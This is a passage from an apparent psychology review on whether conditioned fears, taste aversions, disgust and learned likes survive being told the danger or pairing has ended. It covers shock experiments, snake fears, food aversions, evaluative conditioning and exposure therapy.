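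This finding needs more support. Sixty-eight people took part, but the main analyses used only the 20 in each group whose skin responses showed that they had learned the first arrangement. One test found a lingering response in part of the right amygdala but not across the whole region. Other studies have found that a threat people have only heard about can activate the amygdala, and that damage to the left amygdala weakens the bodily signs of such a fear. Atlas et al. suggest that the amygdala may respond to described threats mainly when no real shocks occur.

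They also suggest that the amygdala's activity may track how reliably a cue has predicted events, rather than danger. That reliability helps determine how quickly the brain should learn about the cue. In that case, a lingering response to the old face would not be leftover fear. Either way, the informed group's skin responses switched at once, so the amygdala was not controlling how much they sweated.

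### Very painful shocks

The experiments so far mostly used shocks that people had agreed were bearable. In 1964, Bridger and Mandel used a fixed shock level that all their participants found very painful. One group received a shock with a particular light 20 times. Another group only heard the threat that the shock would come. By the end of training, both groups responded more to that light than to a safe one, and to a similar degree. Bridger and Mandel then announced that there would be no more shocks and removed the electrode. People who had only heard the threat stopped responding more to that light than to the safe one, but those who had felt the shocks continued to do so.

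They later argued that responses to mild shocks reflect only what people expect, and that only real pain produces a fear that outlasts the expectation. If so, the success of announcements in most laboratories is weak evidence about fears that began with serious harm. But the evidence is mixed. In 1965, Bridger and Mandel used the same kind of painful shock and found that an announcement reduced the response but did not remove it. Luck and Lipp's review is inconsistent about whether the announcement also made the response fade faster. The two studies from 1963 found that stronger shocks made no difference, but their participants had set the upper limit themselves, so neither study tested severe pain.

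It is also uncertain whether Bridger and Mandel's participants believed what they were told. Mandel and Bridger reported that a tenth refused to continue and that many were afraid or angry about staying. People in that state might well distrust an experimenter who says the pain is over.

In 1980, Fuhrer and Baer tried to find a similar resistance with milder shocks. They told everyone that the shocks were over, then separated people who no longer expected a shock from those who still did. The people who no longer expected one continued to respond more to the danger cue for the first three trials, but not from the fourth trial on. This looks like fear at odds with belief, though the experiment had no uninformed group for comparison.

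Painful heat gave a different result from painful shocks. In *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain*, Atlas, Dildine and colleagues (2022) taught 40 volunteers that one sound came before heat at the limit of what they could tolerate and another before barely painful heat. Moderate heat also followed both sounds, and volunteers rated it as more painful after the sound that warned of intense heat. When the researchers told one group that the sounds had swapped meanings, the effect reversed in that group, and the model that best fitted its ratings used only the instructions. Instructions can therefore change some learned expectations even when the expected pain is severe, although this result concerns ratings of pain rather than fear of the sounds.

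### Whether the calm lasts

Many experiments end within an hour of the announcement. Wendt and colleagues brought 112 of their students back the next day. All three groups again startled more at the shock face than at the safe one, even before the experimenters attached a shock electrode, and the previous day's announcement made no difference. The gap in skin conductance returned only once the electrode was back on, and the announcement had not reduced it either. In Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt's experiment, the announcement also did not stop startle from returning after a fresh shock, although it kept people from expecting more shocks with the picture.

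Two ideas introduced earlier could explain why. The announcement makes the safe trials less surprising, so people may learn less from them. It may also act as part of the context, so that people need a reminder the next day. In a 2017 study by Javanbakht and colleagues, information given before extinction helped the next day only if the experimenters repeated it. Wendt and colleagues mention one contrary study, in which telling people beforehand that another shock was extremely unlikely reduced the later return of their expectation of shocks.

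*Timing Matters* (Lipp, Merz and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing directly in 240 people, half of whom had an anxiety disorder. (Annalisa Lipp, who led the study, is not the Lipp who worked with Luck.) On the first day, participants saw pictures of an office where a lamp shone blue or yellow. One colour came with a shock on five of its eight showings, and the other never came with one. On the second day, the lamps appeared in a different room without shocks. On the third, they appeared in the office, the second room and a new room, again without shocks. The experimenters then gave four shocks while the screen was black and repeated the test in all three rooms.

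One group heard nothing about whether shocks would come. A second group heard before the second day's session that there would be no shocks that day. A third heard after that session that there would be none the next day, and a fourth heard both announcements.

On the second day, people who had heard the news sweated less at both lamps, especially in the first half of the session. The news did not reliably shrink the average difference between the lamps, but the difference disappeared after the early trials in people who had heard it and lasted almost to the end in people who had not. The news helped both patients and healthy people, though informed patients sweated more at first than informed healthy people. An earlier study by Duits and colleagues had found that patients benefited more than healthy people, but that result was for startle responses.

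Oddly, informed patients rated a shock as more likely with the danger lamp than uninformed patients did, even though they were sweating less. This may be partly because the question was whether they thought the picture "is paired with an electrical stimulation", which someone could take to be about the first day.

The pleasantness ratings agree with Luck and Lipp's finding that dislike survives an announcement. People who had heard the news beforehand came to rate both lamps less negatively during the second day than people who had not, which Lipp and colleagues present as a new effect. But the gap between the lamps' ratings, which measures the dislike people learned from the shocks, did not change. People who know that they will not be shocked may simply feel better about everything in the session. The experimenters collected ratings only before and after the session, so they could not see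 whether the gap changed briefly in between. By the third day the announcements had no detectable effect on the ratings.

On the third day, people's skin responses depended on which announcement they had heard. The table shows whether each group still responded more to the danger lamp than to the safe one.

| When people heard the news | Before the four new shocks | After them, in the office | After them, in the second room | After them, in the new room |
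|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Before the safe session | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| After the safe session | No | No | Yes | No |
| Before and after | No | Yes | No | No |

Before the new shocks, the announcement made ahead of the safe session had no lasting benefit, which agrees with Wendt and colleagues. The announcement made after that session removed the difference in responses to the lamps, in both patients and healthy people. Lipp and colleagues think it strengthened the memory of safety while that memory was still settling. A simpler explanation is that people may have stayed calm because the later announcement promised them a third day without shocks, whereas the earlier one covered only the second day. Giving another group the same promise on the third morning would have helped to separate the two explanations.

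The four shocks then contradicted that promise, and the results became inconsistent. Lipp and colleagues emphasise that people who heard the news only after the safe session showed no returning fear in the office or the new room. But their fear returned in the second room, where they had learned that the lamps were safe. People who heard both announcements did no better than people who heard neither. The overall effect was small and only weakly supports the claim that hearing the news late protects people from relapse.

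Most useful facts about danger stay true for more than a day. Jane's neighbour can tell her that Fido has never bitten anyone, and that will still be true tomorrow. If announcements fail the next day because they no longer apply, a lasting fact like this one might continue to calm her. But if they fail because people need reminding, Jane may have to hear it again before each visit.

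## Snake fears, food aversions and disgust that resist knowledge

Most of the announcements so far concerned faces, shapes or lamps, which few people fear outside a laboratory. Many people fear snakes and spiders, though, and someone who vomits after eating a food can dislike it for years. In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared people to learn certain associations, and that these associations are hard to unlearn. If so, knowing the facts may not remove some of the most common fears and dislikes.

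### Seligman's three predictions

In his preparedness hypothesis, Seligman proposed that people quickly learn to fear things that threatened the lives of early humans, that this fear is slow to extinguish, and that information does little to reduce it. The hypothesis contradicted psychologists' earlier assumption that any cue could become frightening as easily as any other, which *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* calls the equipotentiality principle.

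A fear could have one of these properties without the others. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a fear that is learned faster should also fade faster, because the same learning rate governs both. With a rate of 0.5, three shocks would raise a snake picture's threat value to 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a neutral picture with a rate of 0.3. Three safe trials would then lower the snake picture's value to 0.11 and the neutral picture's to 0.23. If fear of snakes both forms quickly and fades slowly, people must learn more from a shock than from its absence, or something besides the learning rate must be involved.

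Atlas and Phelps (2018) found higher learning rates in people who saw snakes and spiders (*Prepared stimuli enhance aversive learning without weakening the impact of verbal instructions*).

The evidence for slow extinction is weaker. In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies that compared skin responses to snakes and spiders with responses to neutral pictures. Only 10 of 27 tests found significantly slower extinction for the animals, and the reviewers concluded that the effect replicates poorly. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that small studies will often miss a real effect, so counting successes and failures proves little. Very small p-values were also more common among the significant results than selective reporting alone would produce, which suggests that the effect is real. But it is small. Del Giudice roughly estimates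 that it explains about 1 per cent of the variation in responses, excluding studies from the laboratory of Arne Öhman, who did much of the early work. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take 100 to 230 participants, and the typical study had 54. Del Giudice thinks that preparedness may be too weak to explain why people develop phobias.

### Snakes and spiders after the announcement

Hugdahl and Öhman (1977) tested the prediction about information in *Effects of instruction on acquisition and extinction of electrodermal responses*. They paired shocks with a picture of a snake or a spider for some people and with a circle or a triangle for others, then told half of each group that there would be no more shocks. This eliminated the electrodermal response to the shapes, but the response to the animals remained as strong as in people who had not been told.

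That result concerns the early part of the skin response, which is tied to attention. Luck and Lipp report nearly the opposite for the later, anticipatory part. It stopped differing between the two animals whether or not people had heard the announcement, but kept differing between the two shapes even in people who had heard it.

Other experiments found resistance, though not always of the same kind. In 1975 Öhman, Erixon and Löfberg found that early responses to snakes survived the announcement. They could not compare this with responses to houses and faces, which had faded even in people who heard no announcement. Soares and Öhman (1993) found that the announcement eliminated the response to flowers and mushrooms but only reduced the response to snakes and spiders. Some response remained even when they showed pictures of the animals for 30 milliseconds and then covered them with another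 image. Lipp and Edwards (2002) found resistance only in the later part of the skin response. If attention persists in one laboratory and anticipation in another, it is hard to say exactly what the announcement fails to change.

Cook, Hodes and Lang found no resistance in 1986. In one experiment, they used either a shock or a loud noise and measured heart rate and skin conductance. Once people had heard the announcement, their responses to the danger picture and the safe one did not differ on either measure, whether the pictures showed snakes and spiders or flowers and mushrooms. The difference remained only in people who had received shocks with the animals and had not heard the announcement. In another experiment, with a noise and a vibration against the skin, the announcement again had the same effect for animals and neutral pictures.

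Six of the eight experiments in Luck and Lipp's 2016 review found that responses to the animals resisted information, and both exceptions came from Cook, Hodes and Lang. But in nearly all eight, some participants saw the animals and others saw the neutral pictures. This is a weakness because a person who spends half an hour looking at snakes may become more anxious in general, and that anxiety could keep the responses going without any special resistance to information. The groups were also small. Hugdahl and Öhman analysed 56 people and Lipp and Edwards 64, in each case split into four groups.

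Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, ran three experiments that showed both kinds of picture to the same person, which removes the difference in general anxiety. One gave inconclusive evidence that fear of snakes and spiders survived the announcement. Another compared these animals with pointed guns, which are dangerous but too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to fear them. It gave strong evidence that the announcement reduced both fears, and found no difference between them.

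Experiments that switch which picture signals a shock give the same result. In 1981 McNally told people who had received shocks after a snake picture that the shocks would now follow only the spider, and Mertens and colleagues report that the skin responses switched too. Atlas and Phelps found that the switch was immediate, even though the same kind of picture had sped up learning from the shocks themselves. A fear that is learned quickly can therefore still respond to information. Fear of snakes may be somewhat easier to learn and slower to extinguish, but the better-controlled experiments suggest that people lose it about as readily as other laboratory fears when told the danger is over.

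### Why snakes might still seem special

Seligman's explanation for the early findings, if some of them were real, is that evolution shaped the learning. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001), Öhman and Mineka later proposed an evolved fear system that is largely closed to conscious control. A 1978 experiment by Hugdahl is hard to reconcile with this view. Some participants received shocks with a snake or spider, while others were only told that a shock would sometimes follow it and never received one. In both groups, the early skin response persisted after the announcement that the shocks were over. If a warning is enough to produce the fear, the system behind it can't be closed to information in general. It would have to respond to warnings but not to reassurance, which is possible, since missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm.

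Davey, a psychologist who doubts that evolution supplied ready-made associations, proposes instead that people already expect bad things to follow snakes and spiders, and that this expectation both creates and maintains the link with shock. People would have this expectation whether they had felt a shock or only heard about one, so his explanation fits Hugdahl's result.

If Davey's explanation is right, the persistent response also may not be recalcitrant. Someone who believes that snakes are dangerous, as some are, can accept that the shocks are over and still find the picture alarming, without the fear contradicting what they believe.

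Research on ordinary fears gives this view some support. In *Understanding animal fears*, hardly any participants had had a bad experience with an animal they feared. Perceived unpredictability accounted for 98 per cent of the differences in how much people feared various animals, and perceived uncontrollability accounted for 94 per cent. These figures don't establish whether the beliefs or the fear came first, because someone already terrified of spiders may judge them unpredictable for that reason. Evolution could also still contribute to these fears. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes research with infants and toddlers which found that children aren't born with these fears but can learn them very quickly.

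Luck and Lipp describe experiments in which announcements reduced fear of angry faces, and fear of Chinese faces among white participants in Australia. Neither fear showed the resistance that the early studies had found with snakes. If fear of snakes resisted information only because snakes threatened early humans, fears of other threats they faced should have resisted it too.

### Learning to avoid a food

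Taste aversion is a much better example of prepared learning. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water that set off clicks and flashes of light whenever they licked it. Some of the rats then became ill, and others received shocks to their feet. The experimenters later offered the flavour separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavour, while those that had been shocked drank the flavoured water but avoided plain water that came with the light and noise.

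The rats connected illness with what they had tasted, and pain with what they had seen and heard. Unusually strong learning can't explain this pattern, because every rat had experienced both kinds of signal. The shocks were strong enough to make rats avoid the light and noise, but did not make them avoid the flavour.

Taste aversions also form across delays that would prevent most other kinds of learning. Garcia (1981) recalls that waiting up to half an hour before making rats ill hardly weakened the aversion. *Conditioned taste aversions* (Lin, Arthurs and Reilly, 2016) reports that animals form strong aversions when illness begins one to six hours after the taste, and that one experiment found an aversion after a 24-hour delay. People report aversions after delays of up to seven hours. A single illness is often enough, particularly if the food was new.

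Lin and colleagues argue that this kind of learning occurs regardless of what caused the illness. Rats acquire an aversion even if they are unconscious from the end of the meal until the illness is over. The learning seems to require only that the illness follow the taste. Animals will therefore often avoid safe foods, but that mistake usually loses them only a meal, whereas returning to a poisonous food may kill them. For most of human history poison mainly entered the body through the mouth, so it was reasonable to blame the last unfamiliar food.

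### When people know that the food was harmless

The best-known human case is Seligman's own. Logue recounts in *Aversion to Food* that Seligman ate steak with béarnaise sauce and then became ill with what was clearly stomach flu. A colleague who had not eaten the steak caught the same illness, and Seligman's wife, who had eaten it, did not. Seligman was convinced that the sauce had not made him ill, but he could no longer stand it.

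Ilene Bernstein reproduced the essential part of the sauce anecdote in an experiment with children who had cancer. According to *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, some children tasted Mapletoff, an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream, before chemotherapy that causes nausea. Others played with a toy instead, and a third group ate the ice cream but did not receive drugs that upset the stomach. When Bernstein offered the ice cream two to four weeks later, children who had eaten it before the nauseating drugs were much less willing to have it than the others. Bernstein and Webster found the same in adults in 1980.

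People also develop aversions to familiar foods, though less reliably. *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* reports an experiment in which 62.5 per cent of children developed an aversion to something they had eaten a few hours before nauseating chemotherapy. Of the children whose drugs did not cause nausea, 35.4 per cent also developed an aversion, so nausea probably explains less than half of the aversions in the first group.

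Bernstein writes in *Development of food aversions during illness* (1994) that such aversions "seem to defy cognition", because they develop even though people are clearly aware that the food did not make them ill. That awareness is plausible in adults who have had their treatment's side effects explained to them, but less certain in young children. More importantly, the experiments varied whether people had the ice cream and the drugs together, not what people knew. They show that knowledge doesn't prevent the aversion, but not whether understanding the cause weakens it somewhat.

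Surveys suggest that food aversions are common. Garb and Stunkard's *Taste Aversions in Man* (1974) surveyed 696 people, and Bernstein reports that 38 per cent of them recalled at least one aversion, as did 65 per cent of the college students surveyed by Logue, Ophir and Strauss in 1981. In Garb and Stunkard's survey, a stomach illness was involved in 87 per cent of cases, and a single illness could produce an aversion that lasted for many years. These totals include both people who had eaten something bad and people who wrongly thought they had. An aversion is recalcitrant, like Seligman's, only if the person knows that something else caused the illness, so recalcitrant food aversions must be rarer than the totals suggest.

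It is easier to explain why such an aversion persists if the illness has changed how the food tastes. According to *Classical Conditioning*, Seligman avoided the béarnaise sauce because it had come to taste bad, not because he expected it to make him sick. Learning about the flu corrects a belief about what the sauce did but doesn't make it taste better.

People with food allergies illustrate the difference between instrumental and intrinsic aversions. In 1982 Pelchat and Rozin surveyed people who avoided foods they were allergic to. Those whose reaction included nausea said they disliked the taste, while those who got hives or mouth sores liked the food as much as ever and wished they could eat it. Hives cause an instrumental aversion, so people who got them would have no reason left to refuse the food if a doctor told them their allergy had gone. People who had felt sick might still find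 it revolting after the same news, because nausea causes an intrinsic aversion.

This division may depend on how researchers ask. *No unique role of nausea attributed to eating a food* (2001) repeated the usual kind of survey with students in Britain and found, as before, that nausea causes more dislike than other symptoms. But when members of the public described their symptoms first and answered questions about disliking the food on a later occasion, nausea had no special role. Fear of the symptom was also more common than dislike of the taste. A fear of being sick again depends on a belief about the food, so good information ought to help some of these people.

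Severity and avoidance may matter as well. More intense illness produces stronger aversions, and Lin and colleagues point out that chemotherapy is far harsher than anything experimenters normally give animals. A drink patients had before treatment can later make them feel sick on its own, so tasting it again is not a safe trial. Someone who never orders béarnaise sauce again also has no safe trials.

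Doctors have had more success redirecting the aversion to another food than trying to reason patients out of it. Logue describes the "scapegoat technique", in which patients eat something unfamiliar along with their normal food just before chemotherapy. They develop an aversion to the unfamiliar food and can keep eating their normal food.

### Disgust at things known to be harmless

Taste aversions follow an actual illness, but people also reject things that have never harmed them and that they know are safe. Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff studied this in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (1986). Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then put a sugar label on one bottle and a sodium cyanide label on the other, choosing which bottle got which label. Although they knew both bottles held sugar, they were less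 willing to drink sugar water made from the one with the poison label.

The same researchers briefly dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice, and people liked the juice less afterwards. People also preferred fudge in an ordinary shape to the same fudge shaped like dog faeces. Rozin and colleagues compared these reactions to two supposed laws of magic that anthropologists had described in traditional societies. One is that things continue to affect each other after they have touched, as with the cockroach. The other is that things that look alike share deeper properties, as with the fudge.

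Correcting a belief about harm is unlikely to reduce disgust much, because harm is not the main objection. Logue distinguishes foods that people consider dangerous from foods that disgust them. Someone would eat a poisonous mushroom if a medicine reliably prevented the illness, but most people would refuse any amount of urine, however well disguised. Sterilising the cockroach removes the germs, but people object mainly to eating a cockroach at all.

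An evolved tendency to avoid sources of infection would explain why contact matters so much, but not which things disgust people. Logue attributes much of that to learning from others. Most American children learn that insects are disgusting. Many vegetarians feel the same way about meat, and some Jews who keep kosher feel that way about meat served with dairy products.

The sugar experiment is harder to explain by disgust or evolution, since sugar is not disgusting and early humans never saw cyanide labels. Participants had learned the word's meaning from other people, and it affected them even when they had put the label on the bottle themselves and knew it was false. But they gave up nothing by choosing the other cup, because the two drinks were identical. Faint unease would be enough to decide such a choice, and strong thirst or a small payment for drinking from the bottle marked as poison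 might overcome it.

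## Learned likes and dislikes after the pairing stops

An advertiser who shows a new perfume beside a famous actress hopes people's liking for her will spread to the perfume. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, a change in how much someone likes a thing because it has appeared with something they already like or dislike. The dead cockroach in Rozin's experiments had a similar effect on how much people liked the juice. In a laboratory, the pairing may be just two pictures on a screen, so experimenters can end it and see whether the liking ends too.

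### The Leuven experiment

Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), in *Once in contact always in contact*, tried this with 32 students at the University of Leuven. Each student rated photographs of faces from −100 (very disliked) to +100 (very liked). The experimenters picked out the student's three most liked faces, the three most disliked and several roughly neutral ones. They then showed each neutral face ten times, always followed by the same liked, disliked or neutral face. The students believed they were helping with research on depression and that electrodes on their fingers were recording their reactions. After rating the neutral faces again, they saw each one alone five or ten times and gave a third rating.

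| Neutral faces that came before | Rating at the start | After the pairings | After the showings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked faces | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| Disliked faces | −4 | −10 | −7 |
| Other neutral faces | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The gap between the top two rows was about 30 points after the pairings, 29 after extinction, and still 29 two months later, when 31 of the students came back. About 8 of those points existed before the pairings, because some students had too few neutral faces, so the experimenters put slightly liked faces in the liked pairs and slightly disliked ones in the disliked pairs. The learned difference was therefore about 22 points, and extinction barely reduced it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the learning rate of 0.3 used earlier, showing each face by itself ten times would have cut it to less than 1 point.

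### A liking that predicts nothing

Baeyens and colleagues thought that when one face always came before a repulsive one, the first face itself became unpleasant for their students to look at. On this view, a student need not expect the repulsive face to follow, so when the first face appears alone, no prediction has failed and she has nothing to correct. They distinguished this from signal learning, in which she would dislike the first face because she took it to mean that a face she disliked was coming. Her dislike should then fade once she saw the first face alone, because her expectation would have proved wrong.

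The students' answers to questions about the pictures fit this view. They could confidently report only 36 per cent of the pairings, and those who noticed more pairings did not show larger changes in liking. Nobody who noticed a change in their own ratings attributed it to the pairings.

Cached value can't easily explain the result either. It is still a forecast of how good or bad things will be, so it should weaken when the face is shown repeatedly with no outcome. The liking behaves more like an intrinsic desire. Hubin's woman wants to turn on taps for its own sake, so she has no reason to stop wanting this when the water is off. Similarly, a student who now likes a face can reasonably go on liking it when the other face no longer follows. Surviving extinction therefore isn't enough to make a liking recalcitrant, because the student has accepted no fact that counts against it.

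### Does the resistance depend on the measure?

Davey, the critic of evolved fears, complained that most of these experiments lacked a control group that saw the same pictures paired at random. Baeyens and De Houwer (1995) replied that such a group might be less crucial than he thought. *Resistance to extinction of human evaluative conditioning using a between-subjects design* later reported two experiments with separate control groups, and extinction again had no effect. One of them added a priming test, which is harder to fake than a rating. In this test, a picture appears just before a good or bad word, and people classify the word faster if the picture has the same emotional tone. *Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning* also found that, in fear conditioning, skin conductance responses extinguished but priming effects did not.

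Resistance to extinction looks less absolute in larger collections of data. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010), co-written by two of the Leuven researchers, combined 214 studies. The average effect of pairing was 0.52 on Cohen's d, which measures the difference between averages in units of the spread of scores (0.5 is conventionally a medium effect). Effects were smaller after extinction than before it, but still substantial. They were also stronger in people who had noticed the pairings, which does not fit the Leuven students' results.

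Ratings may drop without a drop in liking, however. *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?* (Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer, 2015) reports three experiments with 784 people. Showing the pictures alone reduced the learned preference in ratings only among people who had already rated the pictures once after the pairings. Even in those people, the preference measured by priming did not change. The researchers concluded that extinction had changed how people arrived at a rating but not the underlying evaluation. People who rate the same thing repeatedly are known to give more weight to recent events. If this explanation is right, the apparent extinction is partly a result of how liking was measured, and the resistance is real. But an earlier rating can't be enough on its own to produce a drop, because the Leuven students also rated the faces after the pairings and their preferences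 held.

What people attend to during extinction also seems to matter. In *Extinction of likes and dislikes*, Vanaelst, Spruyt and colleagues taught students to like some striped patterns and dislike others, according to either the number of stripes or their slant. The students then saw the patterns alone. Those who sorted them by the feature that had been irrelevant during training lost some of their preference (d = 0.43), while those who judged whether each pattern was pleasant or unpleasant lost none. Vanaelst and colleagues suggest that a liked pattern gives a person a small pleasant feeling whenever they attend to its pleasantness, and that this feeling works like another pairing. Under the earlier rule, the person's own reaction replaces the missing outcome, so there is no prediction error. This would be a problem for Brandt, because someone who dwells vividly on a thing they dislike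 may be maintaining the dislike.

### Seven experiments with brands and symbols

Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, tested extinction on a larger scale. They recruited 1,071 people for seven experiments and analysed data from 882. When participants saw appetising food, they pressed a key that replaced it with one of two invented brand names, Morag or Struan. Another key replaced disgusting food with the other brand name. Two further keys replaced Chinese symbols with the same brand names, so each symbol shared a brand name with either the appetising or the disgusting food but never appeared with the food itself.

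People came to prefer the brand that followed good food (d = 1.25) and the symbol that led to that brand (d = 0.93). The experimenters then tried to undo both preferences through extinction. In different experiments, they left out the brand after the food, after the symbols or after both, or showed the brands and symbols one at a time with no keys to press. On average, extinction changed the preference between brands by 0.02 and the preference between symbols by 0.06, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

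The figure for brands is less informative than it looks because it includes an experiment that kept pairing the brands with food, which strengthened the preference, as the researchers expected. Leaving out the brand after both food and symbols is a fairer test of extinction. When the researchers first tried this, the preference between brands fell by 0.44, though the evidence for this was weak. When they repeated it with about twice as many people, the preference didn't fall.

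### Pairing the thing with its opposite

Serving Jane cake whenever Fido comes in would be counterconditioning, which pairs a thing with something of the opposite emotional tone. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues tried this by swapping the foods paired with the brands, so the brand that had followed good food now followed disgusting food. The preference in people's ratings fell by 1.07, a large effect, and the preference between symbols fell by 0.68.

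Other measures changed less. When participants said which of two bottles of milk they would choose in a supermarket, those who had been through the swap did not differ reliably from those who had not. But each person answered only one such question about the brands, and the margin of error was so wide that a large effect could have been missed. The researchers also used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words with two keys and respond faster when a name shares a key with words of the tone they associate with it. On this test, the preference between symbols fell by 0.39, just short of statistical significance. In two other experiments, the researchers left the foods as they were and changed which brand each symbol led to. Ratings of the symbols fell in only one of these experiments, and results on the Implicit Association Test did not change in either.

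Hughes and colleagues report that counterconditioning has sometimes eliminated or reversed a preference in simpler experiments. But its advantage over extinction may be modest. In *Retroactive interference* (2020), Jozefowiez, Berruti and colleagues calculate that a typical earlier study of emotional responses, with 24 people in each group, had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the two methods. In their larger experiments, people watched rapid streams of letters and shapes paired with pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Counterconditioning reduced liking more than extinction did, but only by about 0.2. Extinction did more to lower people's estimates of how often the original photograph had appeared, though this result reversed in a later experiment in which the question itself did not remind people of the original training.

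Likes that an experimenter created ten minutes earlier may also be easier to undo than likes people already had. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to change attitudes and behaviour by pairing, calls the method "minimally efficient" and finds smaller effects after a delay. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists the relevance of evaluative conditioning to everyday life among the most important open questions.

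### Changing the other half of the pair

A liking can also change when the liked thing never reappears. Someone might warm to a stranger who stood beside an admired actor in an advertisement, then like the stranger less after reading that the actor beats his dog. In *Changing likes and dislikes through the back door*, Walther, Gawronski and colleagues found that when they changed how people felt about one member of a pair, feelings about the other changed in the same direction. The effect was stronger when a liked item became disliked than the other way round. It lasted over time and did not depend on people remembering the information that had caused it.

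So information can change a conditioned liking, as long as it concerns the thing the liking came from. Many of these experiments used mild material and paired items of the same kind, such as two faces, and their instructions often suggested judging one item by the other. A strong dislike might be harder to change this way.

### Telling people that the pairings will change

Gast and De Houwer, in *The Influence of Extinction and Counterconditioning Instructions on Evaluative Conditioning Effects*, used words alone to change what people expected. Seventy students read that pictures of a toothpaste and a toilet paper would appear with pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Some then read that the products would appear alone in a second phase, and others that the pairings would be reversed. All of them rated the products before any photograph appeared. Another 176 students took the Implicit Association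 Test with two made-up words. About half had only read about the pairings, and the rest had seen them. The table gives the size of the preference (d) that remained.

| What people read about the second phase | Ratings of products | Implicit test with made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| The items will appear alone | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| The pairings will be reversed | 0.22 | 0.39 |

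Telling students that the pairings would be reversed reduced the preference on both measures. On the implicit test it did so even in students who had seen the original pairings, though it didn't remove the preference. Telling students that the pairings would stop had no reliable effect on the implicit test. It did reduce the preference in their ratings, but that effect disappeared when Gast and De Houwer looked only at students who remembered the instructions correctly. People can also easily adjust their ratings to what an experimenter seems to want. Earlier experiments by Luck's co-author Ottmar Lipp and others had found no effect of either announcement until the pairings changed, possibly because people paid little attention to the instructions.

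### Associations and propositions

Psychologists explain evaluative conditioning in two main ways. Associative accounts hold that repeated pairing builds a link in memory. The brand may become linked to the food, so that seeing the brand brings the pleasant food to mind, or it may become linked directly to a pleasant reaction. People who learn something bad about the food can come to like the brand less too, which favours a link to the food, because a pleasant reaction alone would contain no information about its source. Propositional accounts hold that people form beliefs that can be true or false, such as "this brand comes with good food", and infer from them that the brand is good.

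Each account has trouble explaining why liking persists through extinction, when the brand appears without the food. In many associative models, including Rescorla and Wagner's, extinction weakens the link between the two. Even models in which extinction adds a second memory imply some loss of liking. Some theorists suggest instead that the link depends on how many times the two appear together, and not on how many times they appear apart. That would fit the results, but Hughes and colleagues consider such repairs largely after the fact. They are just as critical of the propositional explanation, which requires that people keep the conclusion after its premises have stopped being true. A defender could answer that one premise remains true, because the brand did come with good food, however often it later appears without it.

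The propositional account does better at explaining what happens when people are told about pairings. If liking rests on belief, reading about pairings should affect liking as much as seeing them does, and in Gast and De Houwer's control groups the two produced preferences of about the same size. An associative theorist can reply that a sentence linking a product with "positive pictures" is itself a kind of pairing.

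The accounts differ most clearly when someone learns that a pairing was false or meaningless, for instance that a computer had matched the pictures at random. On a propositional account, the inference loses its support, so the liking should fall as soon as the person believes this. On a simple associative account, the pairing built a link that remains. Gast and De Houwer's announcements don't show which account is right, because they described what would happen next and did not discredit the earlier pairings. In the nearest case, Rozin's sugar bottle, a cyanide label still put people off drinking even though they knew it was false. That favours the associative account, although the reluctance may have been slight.

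## Exposure therapy and the role of disproved expectations

Seeing a face many times on its own did little to change how much people liked it. Fear responds better to repeated exposure. In exposure therapy, patients repeatedly face what they fear while nothing terrible happens. They may do this in real life, in imagination or in virtual reality, or bring on a bodily sensation that frightens them, such as a racing heart. Exposure is a central part of cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety. Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues found in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* that this therapy had large benefits for panic disorder and social anxiety, and very large ones for specific phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

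Researchers disagree about why exposure works. Fear may wear off with repetition, or patients may change their minds when the disaster they expect doesn't happen. If exposure works by changing minds, it is mainly a convincing way to teach a fact, and it should do little for people like Jane, who already accept that fact.

### One exposure, step by step

Pittig, Heinig and colleagues (2023), in *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders*, describe a German trial in which patients filled in the same form for every exercise. A patient with panic disorder, for example, might fear having a heart attack on a crowded bus. Before the ride, the patient and therapist write down something observable that the patient expects to happen. "I will panic" is unsuitable, because the patient may well panic, and that wouldn't show that the bus is dangerous.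 If the patient says "I will go crazy", the therapist asks what that would look like.

The patient then rates how likely the feared event is, from 0 to 100 per cent, and describes the planned exercise, which might be a ride on a hot, crowded bus without a phone. After the ride, the patient rates how far the feared event happened and how likely it would be if they took the same ride again. Some therapists also ask patients to put the lesson into words. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in the Netherlands in which patients said whether what they had been most worried about had occurred, how they knew, and what they had learned.

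These ratings fit the Rescorla-Wagner rule directly. Suppose the patient thought a heart attack was 80 per cent likely and didn't have one. The prediction was wrong by 80 points, a gap researchers call expectancy violation. If the patient now says 28 per cent, the expectancy change is 52 points. Dividing 52 by 80 gives a learning rate of 0.65, the average in the German trial. A patient who still says 80 per cent after an equally uneventful ride has had the same expectancy violation but no expectancy change, so the learning rate is 0.

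### How a fear goes untested

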